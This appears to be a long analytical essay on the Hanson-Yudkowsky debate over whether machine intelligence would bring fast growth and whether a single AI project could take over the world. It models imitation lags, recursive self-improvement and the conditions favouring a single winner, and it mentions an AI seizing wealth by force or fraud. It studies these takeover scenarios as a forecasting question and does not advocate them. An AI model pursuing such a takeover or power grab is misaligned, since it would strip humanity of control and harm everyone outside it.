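In the machine economy Hanson described in IEEE Spectrum the same month, descent could be very unequal. Investors would scan only the people most likely to make productive workers, then copy the best of them. Hanson expected "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects", possibly leading to a world of trillions of copies of a few very docile human minds. Those few people would have far more copies than any early farmer had descendants, but they would not own the economy. Hanson expected the wealth to go to the owners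 of land and of the businesses that built, maintained or supplied the machines, and to grow about as fast as the economy. Extreme inequality of descent therefore need not come with extreme inequality of ownership, or the reverse.

Hanson ended the post of 19 June tentatively, asking, "Dare we hope this pattern will continue?"

### Three reasons the advantage might keep shrinking

A trend across four transitions, two of which have almost no figures, would be a weak basis for a forecast by itself. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson therefore looked for causes that might make first movers gain less each time. He suggested that the economy had come to double in fewer generations, people had become better at sharing information, and they had come to depend on one another over larger areas.

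The point about generations builds on *Natural Genocide*, a slightly earlier post in which Hanson calculated how quickly ordinary luck wipes out family lines. He modelled droughts, epidemics and raids as a "lineage swap". In each swap, one half of a population, chosen at random, loses a random half of its members, who are replaced by copies of people from the other half. A lineage that makes up one of the halves is equally likely to shrink to half its size or grow to one and a half times its size. Its average size stays the same, but its typical size falls, because one loss and one gain together leave it at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its original size. Hanson assumed an effect half as strong, so that ten swaps typically cut a lineage in half. After a hundred swaps, a lineage of a thousand people has probably died out.

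Growth can make up for these losses. A typical lineage does not shrink if the whole population doubles in less time than ten swaps take. Foragers took a quarter of a million years to double and went through several swaps' worth of bad luck in a tenth of that time, so nearly all their lineages vanished. Farmers doubled about every 900 years, so a farming lineage that suffered less than one swap per century would probably survive indefinitely.

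Assuming 25-year human generations, the economy took about 10,000 generations to double among foragers, 36 among farmers and less than one in the industrial era. If the first movers' lead lasts for a fixed number of doublings, first movers in each successive era had fewer generations to crowd out other people.

Hanson acknowledged that this reason is sensitive to the length of a generation, and machine intelligence could change that length enormously. If a machine mind can be copied in an hour, about 730 generations would pass during a month-long doubling, some twenty times as many as during a doubling under farming. The number of generations per doubling would then rise at the next transition instead of falling.

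Sharing information also reduces the advantage. When one lineage cannot learn from another, a useful discovery, such as a gene that improves the brain, can spread only if its discoverers' descendants replace everyone else. Once people can copy a technique by watching or reading, it can spread worldwide while its inventors' families remain a small part of the population.

Hanson had already applied an early form of this argument to AI in *Two draft papers* (2006), a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that when knowledge builds up in many small pieces that fit together, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. Animals share genes mainly within a species, so one family's own improvements are small compared with those it receives by mating with others. People share ideas through language, copying and trade, so a small group's own discoveries are small compared with what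 it learns from everyone else. Hanson asked why an AI's improvements could not pass to other AIs and to people in the same way. To race ahead, an isolated AI would need a far more effective way of producing knowledge, and sharing within it would also have to be vastly easier than sharing with the outside.

In Hanson's view, a modest internal advantage would not be enough for a single AI to take over, because every person already has one. People can combine the ideas in their own heads far more easily than they can explain them to someone else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people. This comparison is good evidence about human minds but weaker evidence about a system that could run thousands of copies of itself, because the copies might share ideas very easily and on a very large scale.

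In a November 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky later collected with others, Hanson attributed the smaller inequalities of farming and industry mostly to the spread of information. He added that shared standards help because competitors can make better use of a leaked design if their own products work in a similar way. His list of factors also included some that make outcomes more unequal, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, resources that the first to arrive can grab and easily defend, and laws that stop competitors from sharing.

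Hanson's remaining reason was interdependence. Competitors that need nothing from each other can easily displace each other. But a firm that buys parts, power and skilled work from others cannot grow without paying them, so its suppliers share in its gains. Hanson's example was Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. He argued that as trade ties larger areas together, it becomes harder for a small group to leave the rest behind.

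The British example supports only part of the conclusion. It suggests that a single country or company is unlikely to get far ahead of its trading partners, but it also shows a large bloc getting far ahead of people outside it. Such a bloc might be an alliance or an industry with most of the world's computing power. Hanson was arguing against a takeover by one AI or one small project, and the example supports that narrower claim as long as the project depends on others for what it needs to grow.

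Hanson considered the trends towards shared information and wider interdependence "relatively robust", and he inferred from them that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality. He expected people to object that AI was an exception to the old patterns, and compared them to those who had thought the old rules of business didn't apply to internet companies.

Hanson's later view of what caused past transitions complicates the inference. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he concluded that natural selection, human culture, farming and industry had all raised growth more by spreading innovations better than by creating them. If the next mode has the same kind of cause, its gains should spread widely almost by definition. But he noted that brain emulation, which he still considered a plausible cause of very fast growth, would not raise growth mainly in this way, so a growth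 explosion from emulations would differ substantially from the earlier cases. He did not discuss first-mover advantage there, but if a mode does not work by spreading ideas, there is less reason to expect its own secrets to spread.

### What a head start is worth

A first mover's gain depends on the imitation lag, the time before others adopt the new way of growing. Suppose the leader immediately starts growing at the new rate, while everyone else stays at the old, much slower rate until the lag ends, then grows as fast as the leader. If L is the lag divided by the new doubling time, the leader gains a factor of 2^L over the others and keeps it afterwards.

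| Time before others imitate | Farming: doubles every 900 years | Industry: doubles every 15 years | Next mode: doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.0001 | 1.004 | 2 |
| One year | 1.0008 | 1.05 | about 4,000 |
| 25 years | 1.02 | 3.2 | about 10^90 |

The last figure is physically impossible, so it means only that the leader would reach whatever limits exist long before anyone else began. A village that took up farming a year after its neighbours lost less than a tenth of a percent, but the other figures show why the same delay could be decisive in a faster mode.

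A project that produced 0.001% of world product, or about $500 million a year in 2008, would have to grow 100,000-fold relative to everyone else to match the rest of the world. That takes about 17 doublings. If the project doubled every month, a one-month lag would raise its share to 0.002%. A one-year lag would raise it to about 4%, making the project very large but still far smaller than the rest of the world combined. With a lag of a year and a half, it would pass the rest of the world. If it doubled every week, a lag of four months would be enough.

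The project's starting size matters far less than the length of the lag. A project ten times smaller needs only three or four more doublings, or about another quarter of a year at the monthly rate.

At these rates, Hanson's "basement" scenario does look unlikely in its most extreme form. He described the fear as an AI that grows powerful enough to take over the world within a few weeks. An economy that doubles every week grows only 16-fold in four weeks. To fit 17 doublings into that time, the AI would have to double about every 40 hours, several times faster than even the fast end of his forecast. His model also treats a transition as a change in the growth rate, not a direct jump in ability, so a new leader starts with no great advantage and has to build one over many doublings. However, growth rates alone do not rule out a lead of a year or two.

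Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on the lag shrinking about as much as the doubling time does. He did not argue that it would. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he made the point about generations conditional on the first movers' lead lasting for "some fixed ratio of a doubling time". Under this assumption, the lead spans fewer generations in each new mode, but the leader's gain in output does not shrink. A lag of two doublings multiplies the leader's relative size by four, whether it lasts 1,800 years under farming, 30 years under industry or two months in the next mode. The gain would shrink only if the lag became shorter when measured in doublings, which would have to come from better sharing of information or greater interdependence.

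In the industrial case, the leader's gain by a factor of 2.8 is about 1.5 doublings, or 22 years at one doubling every 15 years. In an economy that doubles monthly, imitators would have to start within about six weeks to hold the leader to the same gain. The 2.8 figure is for descendants, so it is only a rough guide to output, but imitation would have to become 180 times faster whatever the size of the gain.

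Competitors might be able to imitate an AI leader faster than they could imitate the leaders of the industrial revolution. Leaked software can be copied in hours, whereas building a cotton mill or training a generation of engineers takes years. Hanson also expected machine minds to help organisations make decisions faster. But followers would have to start imitating before they had such machines, while they were still working at human speed.

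A gradual start would help the followers, but only for a while. On Hanson's slower path, the economy takes up to three years to reach annual doubling, so a follower one year behind the leader is at first less than one doubling behind. The next two years contain about 20 doublings, more than half of them in the second year because growth keeps speeding up. If the follower is still a year behind at the end of that second year, the leader is more than a thousand times larger than it would be with no lead.

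The calculation also assumes that the leader can grow at the new rate alone. But if a project needs chips, energy and other people's inventions, and the supply of those grows only as fast as the old economy, it will run short long before it has doubled 17 times. On this view, producers are interdependent and can grow at the new rate only together. Hanson had good economic reasons to expect this, but they concern how production works, and a growth curve fitted to world totals cannot confirm them.

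### Readers' objections

Several readers of the two blog posts objected to using past transitions to predict the effects of AI. One thought that farming and industrial techniques had spread because they were too easy to reverse-engineer to keep secret, but that the owner of an AI could keep its code on a private server and even put it into robots with tamper-proof hardware. The reader concluded that AI might create more inequality than farming or industry had.

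This objection concerns the imitation lag, and Hanson's own description of the machine economy gives it some support. In IEEE Spectrum, he expected firms to train a few machines intensively and then copy the best, and he presumed that strong security would prevent unauthorised copies. Such security would not stop a rival from learning that these machines were possible or from training its own, but it would rule out copying, the quickest form of imitation. The rival's delay would then depend on how long it took to repeat the work.

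The same reader questioned whether descent was the right measure. The reader argued that farming and industry spread "horizontally", as ideas passing between people, so there was no reason to expect the genes of the first farmers or industrialists to spread with them. Hanson replied that every transition would spread horizontally until there was a substantial economy in space or deep underground. One group wiping out the others was the kind of inequality he thought the outside view made unlikely. The reader answered that AI was different because it would replace human brains, and so compete with people as well as with their ideas.

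Another objection, under *History of Transition Inequality*, was that what matters is inequality of power, "as vague as that is", and not the spread of genes or ideas. Hanson had already conceded part of this in his admission about GDP. In the discussion the next day, he also agreed that worldwide inequality of wealth per person was at an all-time high, explaining that the richest had become much richer while the poorest remained at subsistence level. The explanation is reasonable, but industry had therefore increased inequality of wealth, so one of his main claims, that each transition brought less inequality than the last, depends on measuring inequality by descent.

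A reader named Grant raised the problem of delay most directly. Hanson had told him that the outside view gave low odds of a small group taking over the world, and that Grant seemed to be getting high odds from an inside view based on imagined details of how AI would work. Grant replied that he had given no odds. He asked what would happen if a sceptical nation took a generation to overcome its fear of AI. He argued that a delay that long made no difference in the farming age and little in the industrial age, but AI might advance so fast in that time that the few early adopters would gain huge advantages over everyone else. The bottom row of the table above illustrates his point with numbers. In his example, the followers fall behind even though nobody keeps secrets from them, because the delay is political and politics does not speed up with the economy.

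Other readers objected to the method. One pointed out that information sharing and interdependence would not restrain an AI that did not need to share information or rely on other thinkers. Another, named Steven, complained that "by throwing away enough information you can half-prove anything". Hanson replied that people who prefer inside views typically complain that the outside view neglects crucial information. He identified a common bias, but that does not settle the case, because whether a particular AI could do without the rest of the economy depends on that AI and its surroundings.

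Hanson had himself pointed out a gap in the record a few days earlier. The innovations behind the growth modes had improved the world economy overall, so a list of them leaves out "predatory" innovations, which mainly let one group gain at the expense of others. He accepted that the growth data allowed for very large predatory innovations, and a local takeover could be one. An AI that seized existing wealth by force or fraud would not have to outgrow the rest of the world, so it would not need 17 doublings or any particular imitation lag.

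## 2008 to 2013: Yudkowsky objects that the growth curve leaves out its causes

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could extend the growth curve to machine intelligence, whereas several of the other readers who objected in June 2008 doubted that the gains from a new growth mode would spread widely. On 23 June, three days after Hanson's outside-view post, Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Optimization and the Singularity* that past growth rates depended on the kind of mind doing the inventing, and that a self-improving AI would be a different kind. The debate book reprints the essay as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

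### The inventor behind the inventions

Yudkowsky built the essay around optimization processes, his term for anything that searches a large space and finds rare good designs. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce something that rolls. Engineers routinely make such improbable objects, and natural selection makes improbable animals.

Yudkowsky then distinguished the optimizer from its products. Over billions of years, natural selection produced complicated animals, while its own procedure of mutation, reproduction and selection stayed simple. That procedure changed only a few times, for example when sex began to mix the genes of two parents. People invented farming, writing, science and factories, but their brains still had the same parts as those of the first farmers. He thought that even science had only a shallow effect on the brain. The first person to discover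 Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rebuild his own brain to follow it.

On this account, growth sped up because each invention made further inventions possible, even though the ability of each inventor's brain stayed nearly the same. Yudkowsky compared the process to someone who jumps from island to island and finds that good islands tend to lie near better ones, but whose legs never get stronger. The number of inventors did rise, and in Kremer's model that is why population growth accelerated.

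An AI that could understand and rewrite its own code would be different because each improvement would also make it better at finding the next one. In a comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. The distance covered rises linearly if the speed is constant, but exponentially if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered. He proposed making the same change to the history of invention, by feeding the results back into the ability that produced them. He expected that an AI would barely improve itself below some threshold of ability and would improve explosively above it.

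Yudkowsky therefore thought that Hanson was drawing the wrong graph. Hanson plotted output against time, while Yudkowsky wanted to plot the designs produced against the optimization power used to produce them. A graph against time may still be a usable guide while human brains do all the inventing, but not once the inventor's own ability starts to increase.

Readers questioned both halves of this picture. One argued that the brain does rebuild itself, since blind people can learn to navigate by echoes and taxi drivers' brains change as they learn a city. But nobody has used these changes to design a better brain, so they barely weaken Yudkowsky's premise. Another reader pointed out that improvements to a method can run out. The simplest methods for sorting a list of n items take a number of steps proportional to n², while the best general ones take about n log n. For a million items that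 is a gain of roughly 50,000-fold, but no further gain of that size remains. This is a stronger objection, because feedback produces an explosion only while large improvements remain to be found. It leaves open whether the improvements would run out near human ability or far above it.

### A drug that adds five IQ points

Yudkowsky accepted that growth history could be a fair guide to the effects of some inventions. As an example, he imagined that the next big invention was a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points. Human brains would still do all the inventing, only slightly better, and he found it plausible that the economy would then double about every seven years. But he saw no reason why a self-improving AI that thought millions of times faster than people would be limited to monthly doublings. He objected that Hanson seemed to give the one-month figure for both cases, though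 it had to be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI.

Hanson (2008) replied the same day, in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, that his estimate was "unconditional". He was averaging over the possible next innovations and was rather uncertain what growth rate each would bring. He had not predicted that IQ drugs would make the economy double every month.

A forecaster might, for example, give even odds to drugs that make the economy double every seven years and an AI that makes it double every day. The geometric midpoint of those doubling times is about seven weeks, which is close to Hanson's forecast but wrong by a factor of about 50 whichever invention arrives. An unconditional forecast can therefore be reasonable even though it fits none of the cases it covers.

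Hanson's answer removes the contradiction but limits when the forecast applies. The forecast is an average over all possible inventions, so it is no longer the right number once someone assumes that machine intelligence will cause the next transition. Hanson's own magazine article that month came close to assuming this, since most of it explained why intelligent machines were the most likely cause.

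Hanson also noted that the two forecasts might not conflict, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had claimed that a fully self-improving AI would be the next big innovation. Brain emulation could come first and bring monthly doublings, and a self-improving AI could follow with a much bigger jump.

### Looking for the optimizer in the growth record

Hanson tried to derive predictions about past growth from Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the optimizer matter most, he reasoned, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused the next largest jumps. But in his growth data, the arrival of humans, farming and industry brought jumps of similar size. He also found it implausible that writing had caused the jump that came with farming, or science the one that came with industry. Few early farmers could write,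 and what people wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky had not meant to make predictions of this kind. In a comment, he said that farming mattered to him mainly because it supported about a hundred times as many people, and because surplus food later allowed some of them to specialise. He also thought population and output were poor measures of how fast an optimizer works. In a November post, he gave the example of a new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy a day. It replaces the old breed, so natural selection has found a better design, but the same supply of prey now feeds fewer wolves.

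The wolf example shows how growth data can miss real progress, but it also makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test. Hanson pressed him on this, asking why a future change to the optimizer should cause a speedup if past speedups did not come from such changes. Yudkowsky replied in November that a series of growth modes could not contradict his account because it described outcomes but not their causes. Data that cannot contradict his account also cannot support it, so his case for an explosion has to rest mostly on reasoning about what self-improvement would do.

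### Moore's law after the engineers change

Yudkowsky generalized the objection on 18 November in a post called "The Weak Inside View". He used the phrase to mean causal reasoning that can predict the direction of a change but not its size. He distrusted extending any pattern past a change in its causes.

His example was Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months to two years. In 2008, he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be designing the chips. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it much further, past the date when $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that by then machines could be doing the engineers' work. If they thought a million times faster than humans, chips ought to improve faster too. He did not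 say how much faster, or whether the new curve would still be exponential.

The post ended with the question that prompted Hanson's estimate of a quarter to a half for the probability that the series would not continue. Hanson called this "only one or two bits of surprise". One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, which has a probability of one half, and two bits is the surprise of two heads in a row, which has a probability of a quarter.

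With this estimate, Hanson gave up any claim that the series was a law of growth, but he did not say how it might fail. Yudkowsky's question covered a next mode that was too fast or too slow to fit the series, or not exponential at all, and his own objection mainly supports one that is too fast. Someone who expected the series to fail because no new mode would arrive could give the same probability as Hanson and still reject Yudkowsky's explosion.

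Yudkowsky was much more confident that Hanson's numbers would prove wrong. In June, a reader had asked him whether he would conclude that Hanson was just lucky if an AI without carefully chosen goals did no great harm and Hanson was right about the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that this outcome was so improbable on his model that it would mean "I'm stupid".

### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson denied that he was relying on surface resemblances while Yudkowsky studied deep causes. On 19 November, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he argued that the features that matter depend on the question. A hammer's length and the weight of its head matter for how hard it hits, for example, while its colour and texture matter for how it looks on a wall. He claimed that economists who study growth and innovation had already found the features that matter for the creation of machine minds, and that the arrivals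 of humans, farming and industry were similar to it in those features.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied the next day that the choice of category was itself in dispute. He wrote that to use the one word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One relies on observing that it has killed other people, and the other on knowing that a chemical in it stops nerves from driving muscles. The second would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky thought that a forecast about AI needed the second kind of reasoning, and that a category of "things that do sudden growth speedups" did not supply it.

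Hanson denied that his category was an arbitrary list. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's scenario was itself a sudden speedup in a system that depends mainly on knowledge for its abilities and has found a stronger way to feed that knowledge back into growth. He added that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing economic concepts on such systems.

This is a fair description of the scenario, and it explains why growth economics is relevant, but it gives less support to the growth series. Hanson himself had inferred from a handful of cases that each new growth mode speeds up the economy by a similar factor. Economists had not tested that claim, though they had tested ideas such as the feedback between knowledge and output on many economies. The field's standing is therefore little reason to expect a doubling time of a week to a month.

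Yudkowsky's own category was open to the same complaint. One reader of *Whence Your Abstractions?* remarked that "optimization process" was as broad a concept as Hanson's "singularity". It covers both the evolution of bacteria and the work of a software engineer, and anyone who accepts that grouping has already partly accepted a self-improving AI as the next item in the sequence.

### The Lucas critique

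Yudkowsky returned to the argument five years later in a long technical paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In *New report*, he introduced the paper as a compact successor to the 2008 debate and proposed that researchers look for the causes of growth instead of similar historical events. In the paper, he connected his objection to a famous argument in economics.

The economist Robert Lucas published that argument in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But the relationship had appeared while the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it stopped, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and the United States had high inflation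 and high unemployment at the same time.

Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a policy change, forecasters should model what the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists say that a model built from such causes has microfoundations. Yudkowsky asked the same of growth forecasts. Every recorded growth rate depended on human brains of roughly constant design, so a forecast about better-designed minds should start from how growth depends on minds.

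In the paper, Yudkowsky listed about a dozen records of growth and progress, including chess programs, chip factories, human evolution and Hanson's growth modes. Only some of them showed exponential growth. He thought a good causal model would have to explain all of them together, and he saw no reason to extend Hanson's series in particular.

### Computers that design computers

The paper's main example is again Moore's law. When they first met, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why the trend should keep its old pace after computers had far surpassed the brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky concluded instead that if human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should need less and less time for each doubling.

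In Yudkowsky's simplest version, the first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of thinking take nine calendar months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. The total never exceeds 36 months.

This version keeps the engineers at a fixed speed until each doubling is complete. Yudkowsky also wrote an equation in which they benefit from every small improvement at once. If S is the speed of computers relative to the start, and t is the time in months, the equation amounts to:

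dS/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × S²

One factor of S comes from the exponential trend, and the other from the engineers' thinking speeding up with S. The solution is S = 1 / (1 − t/26), where 26 is 18/ln 2, rounded. This is hyperbolic growth of the kind Kremer proposed for population, and it reaches infinity after about 26 months.

| Speed of computers | Human engineers: month | Engineers on computers, in steps: month | Engineers on computers, continuous: month |
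|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 72 | 33.8 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 | 180 | 36.0 | 25.9 |

Yudkowsky did not believe these dates. He concluded from the example only that research should go substantially faster when researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. As an extreme case, he considered minds a million times faster than ours, which he estimated physics would allow. They could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and live through the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. He found it absurd that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

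The example leaves out two things that affect its numbers. The first is rising difficulty. Yudkowsky argued that if chips got harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have kept up an exponential trend. But as he mentioned elsewhere in the paper, the chip maker Intel had put exponentially more money and research time into each generation. If every doubling of speed takes twice as much thinking as the last, faster engineers only just keep up, and each doubling still takes 18 months. If it takes only 40% more, each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, and all of them together take five years instead of three. Intel's costs had doubled more slowly than its chips' performance, which favours Yudkowsky, though by less than his simple version suggests.

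The other complication is work that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment. Yudkowsky discussed this limit elsewhere in the paper. Suppose such work takes up one tenth of the original 18 months. However fast the engineers think, a doubling then takes at least 1.8 months, so the hyperbola flattens into an exponential ten times as fast as the old one. That would be a smaller jump than any between Hanson's modes. For the speedup to match the 60-fold one that Hanson gave for industry, the slow work would have to take up less than 2% of the original time.

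### Where the critique touches Hanson's series

Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would be unfair to treat the conversation with Kurzweil as a model of the debate with Hanson. Kurzweil had extended a steady trend, while Hanson's series already predicts that the present growth rate will give way to a much faster one. Hanson extrapolated from the size of past jumps, in which the growth rate had risen by a factor of between 60 and 250.

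The Lucas critique applies to that regularity too. In the two jumps with the best data, farming and industry, people with much the same brains found a way to make their economies grow faster. Neither case shows how large a jump would be if the inventors could redesign themselves. A forecaster who accepts the critique should therefore give Hanson's doubling time much wider error bars.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that Hanson's estimates were predictably too low. Hanson mainly pictured a future economy in which computers ran more and more copies of brain emulations. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same computing power could also run faster, larger or better-designed minds. He thought all three improvements would usually be worth more than extra copies, and better design most of all, since no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual work. He argued that by counting only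 the copies, Hanson had left out several effects that would all make growth faster.

After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving the factors out of a formal model did not mean he considered them negligible, and that models usually have to neglect some important factors. Yudkowsky printed the reply in a footnote. He agreed with it but maintained that in this case the omissions produced an error in a known direction.

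Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the emulation model, because a model that omits several causes of faster growth will tend to forecast growth that is too slow. But Hanson got the figure of a week to a month by comparing growth modes, not from that model. The comparison includes no mechanism, so it does not exclude better-designed minds. The critique shows that the comparison may be unreliable, but not that its forecast is too slow. The forecast could be too fast if slow physical work limited the speedup in the way described above.

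Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's forecast was too precise. He wrote that nobody knew enough to say that the economy's doubling time in the next mode would be between a month and a year, the range he attributed to Hanson in 2013. He admitted that this kind of argument was suspicious, since it amounts to saying that if he does not know, nobody else can.

Economists who model research still face the same problem. In *Economics of AI*, a discussion from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, the economist Phil Trammell notes that instead of hiring two, three or four employees, a developer could build a single mind that many times as large. Human teams lose much of their effort to coordination, and a larger mind might avoid much of that loss. Estimates from human teams of how research output rises with staff might therefore be wrong for AI.

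### From faster growth to a single winner

Even if Yudkowsky was right about the growth rate, he needed another argument to get from fast growth to a local takeover. Hanson noticed this at once, and wrote in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that Yudkowsky had described what his theory implied for overall growth but had "as yet said nothing" about how much the first movers would gain. Yudkowsky had mentioned in his essay that a self-improving AI might not need to cooperate with others of its own level, but had called that "a separate topic".

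In 2013, Yudkowsky asked why the leading country does not pull further and further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because the genes that improved their brains could not pass to the other species. He therefore agreed with Hanson that the outcome depends on how easily improvements spread.

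He listed conditions that would favour one project:

- Only a few projects are near the front, and they keep their methods secret.
- Their AIs differ so much in design that one cannot use another's improvements.
- The leader finds a crucial algorithm that nobody else has.
- The leader's abilities rise most steeply near the end of the process.

Yudkowsky expected that if many similar AIs traded improvements and each got most of its progress from outside, the whole group would advance together. He leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh the other conditions. He illustrated this with an extreme case that he did not find plausible, in which a simple trick turns an AI into a superintelligence in five seconds and no competitor is likely to find the same trick in that time.

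The leader's advantage depends on the shape of the growth curve as well as its speed. If a follower repeats the leader's path seven days later and both grow exponentially, doubling every month, the leader is always about 18% ahead. If they grow hyperbolically, the lead widens. On the continuous path in the table above, the leader is 1 + 7S/790 times as fast as the follower, where S is how many times the leader has improved since the start and 790 is the number of days in the 26 months. The leader is not quite twice as fast as the follower after a hundredfold improvement, and about 9,000 times as fast after a millionfold improvement.

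These are the two ends of the range Yudkowsky gave in 2008. A week's lead matters little at the low end but could be decisive at the high end. His objection to the growth curve therefore makes a local takeover more plausible only if the feedback continues through a very large improvement and stays inside one project. If the faster computers go on sale to everyone, the same equation describes the whole industry and no project gets ahead.

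Hanson's later case against a local takeover also focused on what happens inside AI projects. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, quoted on the website of Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, Hanson compared the scenario to the plot of a supervillain comic. His first reason for doubting it was that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance. If that continues, a project is unlikely to get far ahead of the others by finding a better design, however fast the economy around it grows.

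## June to December 2008: which past events are the right precedents

Yudkowsky thought new designs had left everything else behind in the past. He named two, the first molecule that copied itself and the human brain, and left out farming and industry. He objected to farming as a precedent on 12 November 2008, when Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest in UberTool, his imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries.

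Hanson based UberTool on an ordinary feature of technology. One type of tool often helps people improve another, and sometimes this forms a circle in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools in it improve unusually fast, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he thought that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy for long. UberTool's investors would be betting that there would be another storm with that effect and that one company could keep it to itself.

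Yudkowsky replied that such a company would have to do something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He then objected to that list because farming "sets too low a standard". He saw no reason to expect a smaller effect from an invention that was clearly much bigger than farming. He later wrote that he would compare a self-improving AI only with the dawn of life. He meant even that comparison to show how large an event to expect, and did not extend a trend from it.

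### The first replicator

In *The First World Takeover*, posted on 19 November, Yudkowsky began with the nine billion years after the Big Bang. Things formed by accident and lasted as long as they were stable. A star that burned unusually long did not make later stars burn longer, so successes did not build on one another. Then a chemical pattern on Earth began to copy itself. It may have been a short strand of RNA, or a ring of chemicals in which each helped the next to form.

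He illustrated the change with made-up numbers. If the pattern had one chance in 10^30 of forming by accident, ten billion copies would raise the probability of coming across it to one in 10^20. That is still tiny, and any mountain on the early Earth weighed more than all the copies together. But some copies contained errors, and a few of the altered patterns copied themselves better than the original. Further improvements built on those patterns, a process that had never happened with stars.

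Yudkowsky argued that nobody could have predicted the first replicator by extending earlier trends. Measuring the amount of living matter would not have helped either, because replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have reduced life's total mass but advanced it by billions of years of evolution. He called the first replicator's appearance a takeover because everything alive descends from it and nothing descends from the rocks around it. Sharing improvements was not an issue because there were no other replicators to share them with.

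Hanson replied that he could not imagine Yudkowsky really thought Hanson disagreed with any of this. One reader explained why the story of the first replicator might not count against Hanson. The first replicator was unforeseeable because nothing like it had happened before, but Hanson's series of growth modes already contained sudden jumps, and he expected brain emulation to bring another. This is a good answer to the objection that trends cannot warn of a jump, but it doesn't settle how large the next jump would be or who would gain from it.

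The first replicator is also an imperfect precedent for a local takeover. Its descendants had no rivals, so they could spread slowly and still win. By the dates Hanson used, more than three billion years passed between the first cells and the first animals. Yudkowsky himself noted that few copies of the original pattern are left and that evolution was what really took over. The replicator's descendants have competed with one another ever since, whereas a local takeover would require one AI to keep its power.

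### Why humans did not trade with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky presented his other precedent as a dialogue, "Surprised by Brains", posted on 23 November. Two observers argue about what early humans might achieve, having seen evolution but never an intelligent being. The Believer expects brains that share ideas through language to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic rejects this prediction because evolution takes millions of years to produce better designs, and animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing complex machines. The Skeptic is wrong about what humans will achieve, even though these facts about the past are correct.

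The Skeptic also asks why humans alone should benefit. Chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, and the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The Believer replies that anything a chimpanzee could offer in return for an idea would not be worth the effort of explaining it.

A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose that in a day a human can gather 20 baskets of fruit or make 10 tools, and a chimpanzee can gather 10 baskets or make one tool. To make a tool, the human gives up two baskets of fruit and the chimpanzee gives up ten, so both gain if the human trades a tool for four baskets. The human gains two baskets, a tenth of a day's gathering. If it takes longer than that to explain the deal and make sure the chimpanzee keeps to it, the human is better off without the trade.

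Hanson acknowledged that the early transitions were extremely unequal, and his *History of Transition Inequality* opens with them. A reader there added that probably only one individual used DNA at first, yet all known life now descends from it, and the organisms that used RNA instead have died out. Hanson attributed these outcomes, like the smaller leads of farmers and industrialists, to how easily an innovation could spread to others.

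This explanation fits every case on both men's lists, so the cases cannot settle the dispute. The dispute depends on whether others could copy an AI's improvements. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people could not, since nobody can install a better algorithm in their own cortex. Hanson asked why the improvements would not soon spread to other AIs, and perhaps to brain emulations, and why an AI would go to war instead of trading.

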